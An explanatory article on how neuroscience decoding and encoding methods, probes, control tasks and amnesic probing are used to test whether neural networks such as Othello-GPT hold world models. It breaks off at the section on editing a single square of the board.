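# Neuroscience methods for judging whether neural networks hold accurate world models

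## World models and how scientists read representations

A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit its training data. Nobody specifies the method it learns, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Among other things, they look for a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches the state, and possibly the rules, of the domain that produced the data. A network trained only on written lists of chess moves might track where the pieces are. A language model that answers questions about cities might contain something like a map. Either network might instead rely on patterns in the text, without representing a board or a map.

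Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains and have worked on it for longer. For example, they record many neurons at once while a rat runs through a maze, then test whether they can work out the rat's location from the recordings alone. A decoding model predicts a property of the world from neural activity, while an encoding model predicts neural activity from properties of the world. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of items produce similar activity in both. AI researchers also use decoding models, which they usually call "probes", and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats the two as one method. Artificial networks are easier to study in one respect. Researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate their internal operations with a precision that is not possible in brains, as Beckmann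 and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

### From text to activations

Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which a model might split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". During training, the model receives some text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely next time. The model never receives labels that identify Paris as a place or f3 as the knight's current square.

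A system could predict the next word fairly well by counting which words tend to follow which, and some sceptics think language models do little more. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the training task determines what the model has to achieve, but not how. Finding out how the model does it requires looking at its computation.

That computation runs through layers. In the basic network that Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes, layer $j$ computes

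$$x_j = \sigma_j(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

where $x_{j-1}$ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, $W_j$ and $b_j$ hold the weights, and $\sigma_j$ is a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is an activation: the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. Each number belongs to one unit, and the whole list is comparable to a recording from many neurons. If a layer has 1,000 units, every input lands on a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Points in that space can lie close together or far apart, or in order along a line, and it is these relations that might mirror something outside the network.

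Transformers, the usual design for language models, also carry a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that several layers may therefore read and write the same piece of information, so a researcher who finds a board position at one layer might still have to edit several to change how the network uses it.

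### Two senses of "world model"

People use "world model" both for knowledge of the current state, such as where the pieces are in a chess game, and for knowledge of the rules, such as that bishops move diagonally. Switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Li and colleagues give a definition for knowledge of the current state. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the observation of it that enters the network, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to the layer under study, so that $f_1(\alpha(w))$ is the activation there. The layer contains a world model if some function $g$ recovers from the activation a simplified description of the state, $\varphi(w)$:

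$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the observation comes from a camera, and the simplified description is the robot's place on a floor plan. The equation holds when reading that place from the activation gives the same answer as working it out from the room itself. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple (a weighted sum, for instance), because a complex enough $g$ would do all the interesting computation itself.

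Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. First, an equally simple function must not be able to read the state from the raw input, since otherwise the network could contain the state without having learned anything. This happens more often than one would expect. Some geography can be roughly recovered by a linear function from counts of which words occur near each other, so geographic information inside a language model may not be something the model had to learn. Second, the output must not itself contain the state, since otherwise the task forces the information to be in the network. For example, a network that reports sentiment must contain information about sentiment.

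Good performance does not enter into this definition. Li and colleagues imagine a lookup table that lists every sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the board that results. It would make no mistakes, and it would be odd to say that it models the game. Their definition also leaves out the effects of actions, and for those one has to turn to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. There the core of a world model is a transition rule, which *OpenWorldLib* (2026) writes as

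$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Two companion models predict what the agent observes in each state and what reward it gets. Researchers train such models on observed transitions (*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, 2026). An agent can then run the model forward to try out a plan before acting.

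These simulators are explicit in that their designers decide where the model sits and how it learns, so researchers don't have to search for it. Li and colleagues remark that such a network does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense. In computer vision, the phrase often means a video generator. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers reporting strong progress under one meaning may not be comparable with papers using another.

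The disputed cases, by contrast, concern networks that nobody equipped with a simulator. Such a network might track every piece on a board and still misjudge which moves are legal. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish "state-of-the-world understanding", a grasp of particular facts and how they change, from "principled understanding", a grasp of the rule that connects many facts. Evidence that a network has one kind of understanding does not show that it has the other.

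### Decoding and encoding a position on a track

Suppose a rat runs along a straight track 100 cm long while electrodes record from $p$ neurons. At moment $i$ the rat is at position $y_i$ and neuron $j$ has activity $a_{ij}$. A linear decoding model estimates the position as a weighted sum of the activities:

$$\hat{y}_i = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j a_{ij}$$

*Context value updating and multidimensional neuronal encoding in the retrosplenial cortex* uses this formula to recover an animal's position in a virtual environment. The same formula is a linear probe when its inputs are the units of one network layer instead of neurons.

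Choosing the weights is a matter of making the errors small. Ridge regression, a common method, minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Without it, a decoder with hundreds of neurons and few recorded moments can fit the noise in the data almost perfectly and then fail on new data. When the property is a label instead of a number, such as the left or right half of the track, the decoder is a classifier, which computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold.

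A single neuron is seldom enough to decode a variable such as a rat's position on a track. A place cell, for example, is active mainly when the animal is in one spot. If that spot is the 50 cm mark, the cell's activity is equally low at 10 cm and 90 cm, so no weighting of that cell alone can distinguish the two positions. A population of place cells with spots spread along the track does much better. Scaling their activities to sum to one, multiplying each by the position of its cell's spot, and adding the results gives a value near the rat's true position.

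The usual score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. If the true positions are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cm and the decoder outputs 20, 30, 40, 80 and 80, the squared errors add up to 400 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 4,000, so $R^2$ is 0.9. A decoder that answered 50 every time would score 0, and a worse one would score below zero.

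An encoding model takes the position as given and predicts the activity of a single neuron or unit:

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = b_{0j} + \sum_k b_{jk} x_{ik}$$

Here the $x_{ik}$ are features of the world at moment $i$. How well the regression fits depends heavily on which features we choose. With raw position as the only feature, the best straight line for the place cell at 50 cm is flat and $R^2$ is about zero, even though the neuron's firing clearly depends on position. If we instead divide the track into ten bins and let each feature be 1 when the rat is in that bin and 0 otherwise, the same regression recovers the bump. This is why Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treat each set of features as a hypothesis about what a patch of brain represents. They fit a separate model for every voxel, the small cube of tissue that a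 brain scanner measures. A typical scan has about 100,000 voxels.

Encoding and decoding models can both show that information is present. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, think encoding models test theories more stringently, because they have to predict the activity itself and, in sensory areas, they run in the same direction as the brain's processing. "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation," they write. Decoding does give a clue about the information's format. If a weighted sum of the activity is enough to decode the information, a downstream neuron or the next layer of a network could read it in one step.

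They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the fitted weights. A decoder may give a large weight to a voxel that carries no information because its noise helps cancel the noise in an informative voxel. Encoding models have a similar problem, called the "feature fallacy". On the track, distance from the start and distance to the end yield the same predictions, so a good fit with one is no evidence that the brain uses it rather than the other.

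These scores mean little unless they come from data that was not used to fit the decoder. For the rat, this means holding out whole laps, because neighboring moments within a lap look much alike. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* describes such a decoder, fitted to a random half of the trials and tested on the other half. The choice of held-out data also limits what the result can show. In Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example of telling cats from dogs, a decoder that succeeds on new recordings of the same photographs shows only that the photographs differ, and it would also succeed on signals from the retina. To show that a brain region separates cats from dogs as categories, the decoder has to work on new cats and dogs. An artificial network usually gives the same activations each time it gets the same input, so repeating inputs provides no new data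 and the test has to use new ones.

### Four questions for every case

A high decoding score tempts people to announce a world model. It answers one of four questions that any such claim raises:

1. Is the information present in the activations?
2. Does the network use it?
3. Is it accurate, including for unfamiliar inputs?
4. Does it govern the output?

Decoding and encoding methods test whether information is present in a representation, but what counts as "present" depends on how much processing the decoder does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before a simple readout can extract it.

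A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to throwing block letters into a pond and reconstructing the word from the ripples, even though the pond has no use for the word. To establish use, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should. In a well-known 2017 example cited by Li and colleagues, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favorable. When they fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

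Accuracy is a separate question from how much information a representation carries, as an example from Baker and colleagues shows. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach to the wrong side of objects, yet their visual system carries as much information about where objects are as anyone else's. A decoder fitted to the objects' true positions would learn to undo the flip. A high decoding score therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the system interprets the information correctly. Researchers call a representation faithful when it matches the true state or structure of its domain, whether or not the system uses it well to guide behavior. The hardest test of faithfulness uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the network learned from.

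Finally, a network may use accurate information while other factors also affect its output. The sentiment unit made the text more positive or negative, but it did not determine the next character. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete when it alone determines the output, and they doubt that anyone will find a complete one inside ChatGPT. They expect many networks to combine a partial world model with rules of thumb, as later studies found in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

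### When a match counts as a representation

These questions rest on a philosophical account of representation that starts from structural correspondence, in which one can pair internal items with external ones so that relations among the internal items preserve relations among the external ones. Place cells are the standard example. Cells for neighboring places excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the room. The internal relation does not have to be spatial, as long as it preserves the pattern.

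A match alone is too easy to find, however, because with enough items and enough freedom in pairing them, almost anything corresponds to almost anything. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued that an isomorphism (an exact structural match) helps to fix what a representation is about only if the system uses it, and so only if it is usable, or "exploitable". Williams divides this into two requirements. First, processing has to be sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in color between neurons might happen to line up with something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the color of a neuron. Second, success at the task has to depend on how good the match is. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but that would not help explain how the frog catches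 flies.

Language models are a hard case for the account because they take in mostly text, and many of them output only text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus still would not know what a coconut is. Anders Søgaard and others have responded by appealing to structural correspondence. They argue that if relations among a model's activations mirror relations among colors or cities, the model may have some understanding of those things without ever having encountered them.

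Williams accepts that this is possible but denies that the match is enough to show it. The way people use color words also mirrors the relations among colors, so a model might rely on its match with the statistics of the words and match the colors only as a by-product. There is evidence that models are sensitive to internal relations. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which adding a vector to a model's activations changed its upcoming output from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding the same vector changed "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Even if it had always worked, the experiment would not show whether the vector works because it matches the world or because it matches the text.

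According to Williams, the answer depends partly on what counts as success for a model, which its training determines. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model trained only to predict the next token would succeed at its task by answering "Warsaw", since that would remain the most likely continuation. Many models are also trained using ratings from human reviewers, who judge answers partly for truth. For those models "Warsaw" would be a failure, and there is more reason to expect internal structures whose function is to match the world.

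Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to say that language models represent real things. They rely on work at Anthropic that found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, made the model return to the bridge in every conversation and, at an extreme setting, identify itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction. It is weaker evidence on Williams's question of whether a closer match with the world makes the model's answers better, because steering pushed the direction far beyond its normal range. Freeborn would distinguish whether a model understands language from whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

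The statistics of text sometimes differ from the facts of geography. For example, the word "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". To distinguish the two in a model, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to fit one more closely, then the other, and seeing which change helps the model more. The nearest experiment in Williams's survey adjusted only the fit with real geography, so it could not make this comparison.

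## Information that can be decoded but is not used

A brain region can contain information about an object without that information detectably affecting what the person does. Neuroscientists learned this largely from studying the human visual cortex. They already knew roughly what each area there does, so they could tell when a decoder's results were misleading. Researchers who decode artificial networks have since encountered the same problem.

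### How pattern decoding of brain scans began

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen in blood, which rises and falls roughly with the activity of nearby neurons. In the 1990s most researchers compared how strongly a region responded overall to two kinds of picture. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used this method in 1997 to identify the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. But an overall response hides any pattern within the region. If two voxels (the small volumes that make up a scan) respond with 3 and 1 to shoes and with 1 and 3 to bottles, the average is 2 both times.

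In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues looked at the patterns of brain activity instead. They scanned six people who were viewing faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures, and split each person's scans into two halves. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half correlated better with the pattern for shoes in the other half than with the pattern for bottles. About 96% of comparisons were correct, and 94% were still correct when the team left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories being compared.

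In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) cite the 2001 study by Haxby's team to show that the method can detect information about faces even outside the fusiform face area. Patterns inside the face area also differed between kinds of object that were not faces. The title of the 2001 paper calls these patterns "representations". As Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, that word also implies that the activity serves to convey the information to other parts of the brain, which the experiment did not test.

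### Comparing correct and incorrect trials

Kanwisher returned to the question in 2007 with Sabin Dang and the neuroscientist Mark Williams (not the philosopher discussed earlier). Volunteers lay in a scanner and judged which of three categories a shape belonged to. The task was hard enough that they made mistakes, so the researchers could separate correct trials from incorrect ones. The researchers reasoned that if people rely on the pattern of activity in a region to tell the shapes apart, that pattern should be weaker when they answer incorrectly. A pattern is strong when the activity for two shapes of the same category is much more alike than the activity for shapes of different categories.

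One study compared several brain regions while people judged the categories of shapes. Retinotopic cortex is the early visual areas, where neighboring neurons respond to neighboring points on the retina. The lateral occipital cortex (LOC) lies further along the visual pathway and responds to the shapes of objects. Both contained information about the category, but in the LOC it was detectable only on correct trials. Retinotopic cortex showed no such difference, and still distinguished a shape from the other categories when people misjudged it.

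The researchers concluded that people's judgments draw on some decodable patterns and not on others. Their experiment was an advance on decoding alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Visual signals reach the LOC through the early areas, so the LOC presumably builds its pattern from something in them. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) point out in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that the early pattern might be a by-product of how neurons cluster, or it might be raw material that later areas transform. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. As for the LOC result, a lapse of attention could both weaken the pattern there and cause the wrong answer, even if the brain doesn't use the pattern.

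De-Wit and colleagues argue that this problem arises because researchers who run decoding studies tend not to ask who receives the signal. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a signal carries information only for a receiver that can decode it. The receiver in a decoding study is the experimenter, who can combine signals from voxels across the entire primary visual cortex (V1). A neuron in the next visual area, V2, takes input from only a small part of V1, so it may be unable to combine the same signals.

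Maps in the visual cortex are an example of information that can be decoded but may not be used. From a scan of V1, an observer can work out where objects lie in relation to one another. Researchers could also reconstruct these maps in DF, a patient with brain damage who is severely impaired at judging those relations. Another patient, AG, had qualitatively normal maps but showed a massive loss of visual field in behavioral tests. These cases show that an observer can decode a map from the brain of someone who cannot make the judgments it would seem to support, though they do not show that healthy people make no use of such maps.

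### A network with two units

A very small network makes the problem exact. Suppose an agent runs along the 100 cm track from the previous section. A lamp comes on whenever the agent is past the 50 cm mark, and the agent should press a lever while the lamp is on. Its network has two units. Unit 1 has activity $a_1 = 1$ when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Unit 2 has activity $a_2 = y/100$, where $y$ is the agent's position in centimeters. The output is

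$$o = 1 \cdot a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2$$

and the agent presses the lever when $o = 1$.

Decoding position from unit 2 with the rule $\hat{y} = 100\,a_2$ gives the exact answer every time, so $R^2 = 1$. The encoding model $\hat{a}_2 = y/100$ also predicts the unit's activity without error. More data from the track would not lower either score. Yet unit 2 has no effect on the output. When the agent is at 30 cm, unit 2 is at 0.3 and the output is 0. If we set unit 2 to 0.9, as though the agent were at 90 cm, the output is still 0. If we instead set unit 1 to 1, the agent presses the lever.

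The unit that the network ignores gets the higher decoding score. Unit 1 reveals only which half of the track the agent is on, so if the agent spends equal time everywhere, the best decoder of position from unit 1 reaches an $R^2$ of 0.75.

Checking the decoder against behavior does not help here. Unit 2 is above 0.5 exactly when the agent presses the lever, so someone who recorded only unit 2 could predict every press. The LOC result has the same problem in a less clear-cut form. An experimenter who cannot manipulate the units directly can still learn more by breaking the correlation, for instance by switching the lamp on while the agent is at 30 cm. Baker and colleagues describe frogs that hunt cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms just as they hunt worms. This suggests that frogs detect prey using only the features that worms and cutouts share. The inference fails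 if the frogs process such odd stimuli by some other mechanism.

### The argument against the decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists have accepted, openly or tacitly, that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum. The argument for it is that a downstream neuron can read activity through a weighted sum, as a linear decoder does, so the brain can extract whatever a linear decoder can, and the information is probably there for the brain's use.

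Ritchie and colleagues argue that successful decoding doesn't show what information the brain uses. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because such decoders exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it. Their main evidence comes from V1, where neurons that prefer the same edge orientation sit together in columns. Decoders can tell from fMRI which way a striped pattern is tilted, but for years nobody could say why, because a voxel is more than 2 mm across and too coarse to resolve the columns. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons of one preference, or the decoder may exploit a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity that comes from the edges of the stimulus. So even though V1 does represent orientation, a decoder that succeeds there may be using other information.

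Research on visual motion suggests that the dictum fails even when restricted to the regions where decoding works best. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Baker and colleagues note that interventions on the corresponding area in monkeys change the animals' judgments of direction, which is direct evidence that the brain uses the information there. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from human fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. A later study found a directional bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbors but not in V5/MT+, which seems to explain the difference. Decoding accuracy depended on how the responses were spread over voxels, so it was weak evidence of which area the brain uses to judge direction.

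Low decoding scores can also mislead, because a decoder can miss information that is present. Electrode recordings in macaques show that single neurons in certain face-selective areas distinguish one individual's face from another's. Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from fMRI in the same areas, probably because neurons with different preferences are evenly mixed there and their responses cancel out within each voxel.

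Decoding does not show use, but the best reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that representation may not require use. Baker and colleagues describe a common and legitimate sense in which a state is a representation if it contains information relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could plausibly read. This sense helps explain what visual processing achieves, because later stages cannot add to the information from the retina but can make it easier to read. Showing that a region represents an object's category in this sense explains how the system could recognize objects, but not how it does.

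For brains, the reply is still open to de-Wit's point that a decoder can pool signals no single brain area receives. That problem is smaller in artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit exactly instead of relying on voxels, and the next layer of a transformer could compute any weighted sum of the residual stream that a linear probe computes. Linear decoding in a network is therefore good evidence that information is usable, but poor evidence that it is used, because the next layer may give the decoded direction a weight of zero, as the two-unit network does.

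Ritchie and colleagues accept decoding, but want researchers to link the structure of neural activity to behavior through a model of how people decide. A linear classifier draws a boundary between the activity patterns for, say, animals and non-animals. If people use the same structure, they should be slower to classify pictures whose patterns lie near the boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this slowing with both fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The result is harder to dismiss than a high decoding score because the geometry of the activity predicts the timing of people's responses. However, it is still a correlation, with the limits that the two-unit agent illustrates.

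*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares image-classifying networks with the brains of two macaques, which were recorded as they viewed 3,200 images of animals, boats, cars and other objects. For each pair of categories, the method finds the direction in each observer's activity (monkey or network) that best separates the two, places every image along it, and correlates the placements between observers. This leaves out activity that doesn't help separate the categories. The correlation, corrected for noise, was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. The more accurate networks matched the monkeys less well. The method is better than one that counts every difference in activity equally, but it assumes that each observer uses the best linear readout of its own activity.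 The monkeys viewed the images passively and made no choices, so the results don't show whether they use the information the method finds.

### Confounded labels, strong decoders and misleading weights

A researcher can be wrong about what a decoder has found, even before asking whether the information is used. The simplest way this happens is through confounded labels. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to separate living from non-living things. A colleague later finds the scans and the pictures without the labels. Every living thing in the set happens to be small and every non-living thing large, so the colleague trains a decoder for size. It succeeds on exactly the same patterns, and the data give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

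Real studies come close to this. Haxby's team found a distinct pattern for bottles in the underside of the visual cortex. A decade later, Konkle and Oliva found that patterns in much the same area depend on whether an object is larger or smaller than a person, and in 2013 Konkle and Caramazza found that they also depend on whether the object is animate. A bottle is both small and inanimate, so its pattern may reflect either property. The obvious remedy is a new set of pictures with large living things and small non-living ones. Gessell and colleagues accept this remedy but add that some further property could always coincide with the new labels. That is true in principle, but each well-chosen control still rules out a plausible explanation, so a claim becomes more credible as it survives more of them.

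A decoder can also be so strong that it does the interesting work itself. Take two units that are each either 0 or 1, and let the property of interest be whether they differ. No weighted sum with a threshold can separate the cases, because (0,1) and (1,0) must fall on one side of a straight line and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. A decoder that can multiply its inputs computes

$$a_1 + a_2 - 2a_1a_2$$

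which is 1 when the units differ and 0 when they match. It scores perfectly, although the comparison takes place only inside the decoder. In the same way, a powerful enough decoder that received nothing but a list of chess moves could learn to replay the game and report the board. Kamitani and Tong warned about this in 2005, in one of the first papers to decode orientation from V1.

The remaining mistake is to treat a decoder's weights as a map of where the information is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's warning about noise, mentioned earlier, has a precise form that Stefan Haufe and colleagues worked out in 2014. Let $s$ be the signal of interest and $n$ an unrelated disturbance, such as a slow drift in the scanner. Suppose one voxel records both and the other records only the disturbance:

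$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

The decoder $\hat{s} = a_1 - a_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly. It gives the two voxels weights of equal size, although the second contains no information about $s$ and serves only to subtract the disturbance from the first.

Haufe and colleagues showed how to convert the weights into something that can be interpreted. For a single decoded variable, the corrected value for voxel $j$ is

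$$p_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_j, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

which measures how strongly the voxel's activity varies with the decoder's output. If the signal and the disturbance are uncorrelated, the first voxel gets 1 and the second gets 0, as they should. The original weights are still the right ones for reading the signal out. They answer how best to extract it, while the corrected values answer where it appears. Gessell and colleagues cite simulations by Anderson and Oates in which nearly any voxel could end up among the most heavily weighted, however active it was. The correction deals with the noise, but it has no bearing on use: in the two-unit network, unit 2 still gets a corrected value above zero for position, although the output ignores it.

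### How language-model research met the same problem

Around 2016, researchers began training probes on language models' activations to find out what the models learn about grammar. The probes easily reached high accuracy, but the results were hard to interpret. Three studies from 2019 to 2021 addressed this problem, using models far smaller than today's.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked in 2019 how much of a probe's score comes from the probe. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, with 45 labels in all. For comparison they designed a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as label 7 and "ran" as label 31. These labels have no connection with grammar, and a probe can learn them only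 by memorizing the vocabulary word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

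Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Researchers had treated small differences in accuracy as evidence of where a model stores grammatical information. The first layer's advantage may have arisen partly because probes can easily identify individual words there.

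Control tasks detect probes strong enough to memorize random labels, but they don't test whether the network uses the information a probe decodes. A linear probe on unit 2 of the two-unit network would pass, even though the network doesn't use that unit, because a probe with one input has almost no capacity to memorize them. Later work added other baselines, such as scores from simple inputs alone and from untrained networks, but these don't test whether the information is used either.

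In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested more directly whether probes can decode information that a model does not need for its task. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each grammatical property they studied, such as verb tense or whether the subject is singular, they built a training set in which that property never varied. If every sentence is in the past tense, tense cannot help a model choose the right answer. Probes still recovered these properties much more accurately than guessing the most common value would.

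Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained, and the inference task did not require the models to discard it. In another experiment, which used artificial data, the property varied at random, independently of the correct answer, and probes still decoded it well above chance. These results show the same effect as the two-unit network, but in models of realistic size. A trained network carries a good deal of information that its task doesn't require, and a probe for a world model may detect some of it.

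In the same year Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg tested use by removing a property and watching what happened to behavior, a method they called amnesic probing. Their model was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which has 768 numbers per token in its standard version. They trained a linear probe for a property and took its direction $w$, scaled to length 1. From every activation $x$ they then subtracted the part that lies along this direction:

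$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Since removing any direction might harm BERT's predictions, they also ran a control that removed the same number of random directions.

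A probe identified coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy before this information was removed. Removing it took out 264 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see in its input from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% after random removal. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them. A probe could also tell whether a word begins a phrase, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this property took out only 36 directions and left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across all the properties tested, how well a probe decoded a property did not predict how much removing it affected word prediction.

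To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%. The random control was essential for interpreting this drop. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop had nothing to do with grammar.

Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property that appears unimportant may survive in a nonlinear form. It also removes anything that correlates with the property, which brings back the problem of confounded labels. A fall in accuracy shows that the model uses something in the removed directions, but not that it uses them to represent the property the researcher had in mind. Changing the property's value is a more demanding test than removing it, because the researcher has to predict the new output. Researchers ran this test on Othello-GPT by editing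 single squares of the board they had decoded.

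## Othello-GPT: reading and editing the board

Othello suits this kind of test because a short program can work out the true board from a list of moves and determine which moves would be legal if one square were different. A researcher who edits a network's representation of a square therefore knows in advance how the network's predictions should change.

### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the center, and black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then flip to the player's color. A player with no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

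Flipping is what makes the board hard to work out from a list of moves. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4 (letters are rows, numbers are columns). Suppose the game opens C5, C6, D6, C4. Black's move to C5 flips D5 to black, white's move to C6 flips it back, and black's move to D6 flips it once more. White's move to C4 then traps C5 against C6 and D4 against E4, and both turn white. The board now looks like this, with every other square empty:

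| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | white | white | white |
| D | white | black | black |
| E | white | black | empty |

Black placed the disc on C5, but it is now white. The disc on D5 has changed color three times, although neither player placed it there.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. The network has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and its only task is to predict the next move. It never receives a board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to C5. The games consist of random legal moves, so the network can learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

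After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%. But the top prediction is a lenient measure. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves and found that the total reaches 7.1% late in the game.

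### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The best linear probe reached 79.6% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 98.3%.

As a control, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. An untrained network's activations still depend on the moves, so a probe can extract some information from them. The best linear probe reached 73.3% on this network and the best nonlinear probe 74.6%. Training the network therefore added about 6 percentage points to the linear score and 24 to the nonlinear one.

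The control makes it less likely that the nonlinear probe was working out the board from the moves, since the same kind of probe failed to do so from random activations. It does not rule this out, because a trained network could encode the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute, without computing the board itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

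### Changing one square

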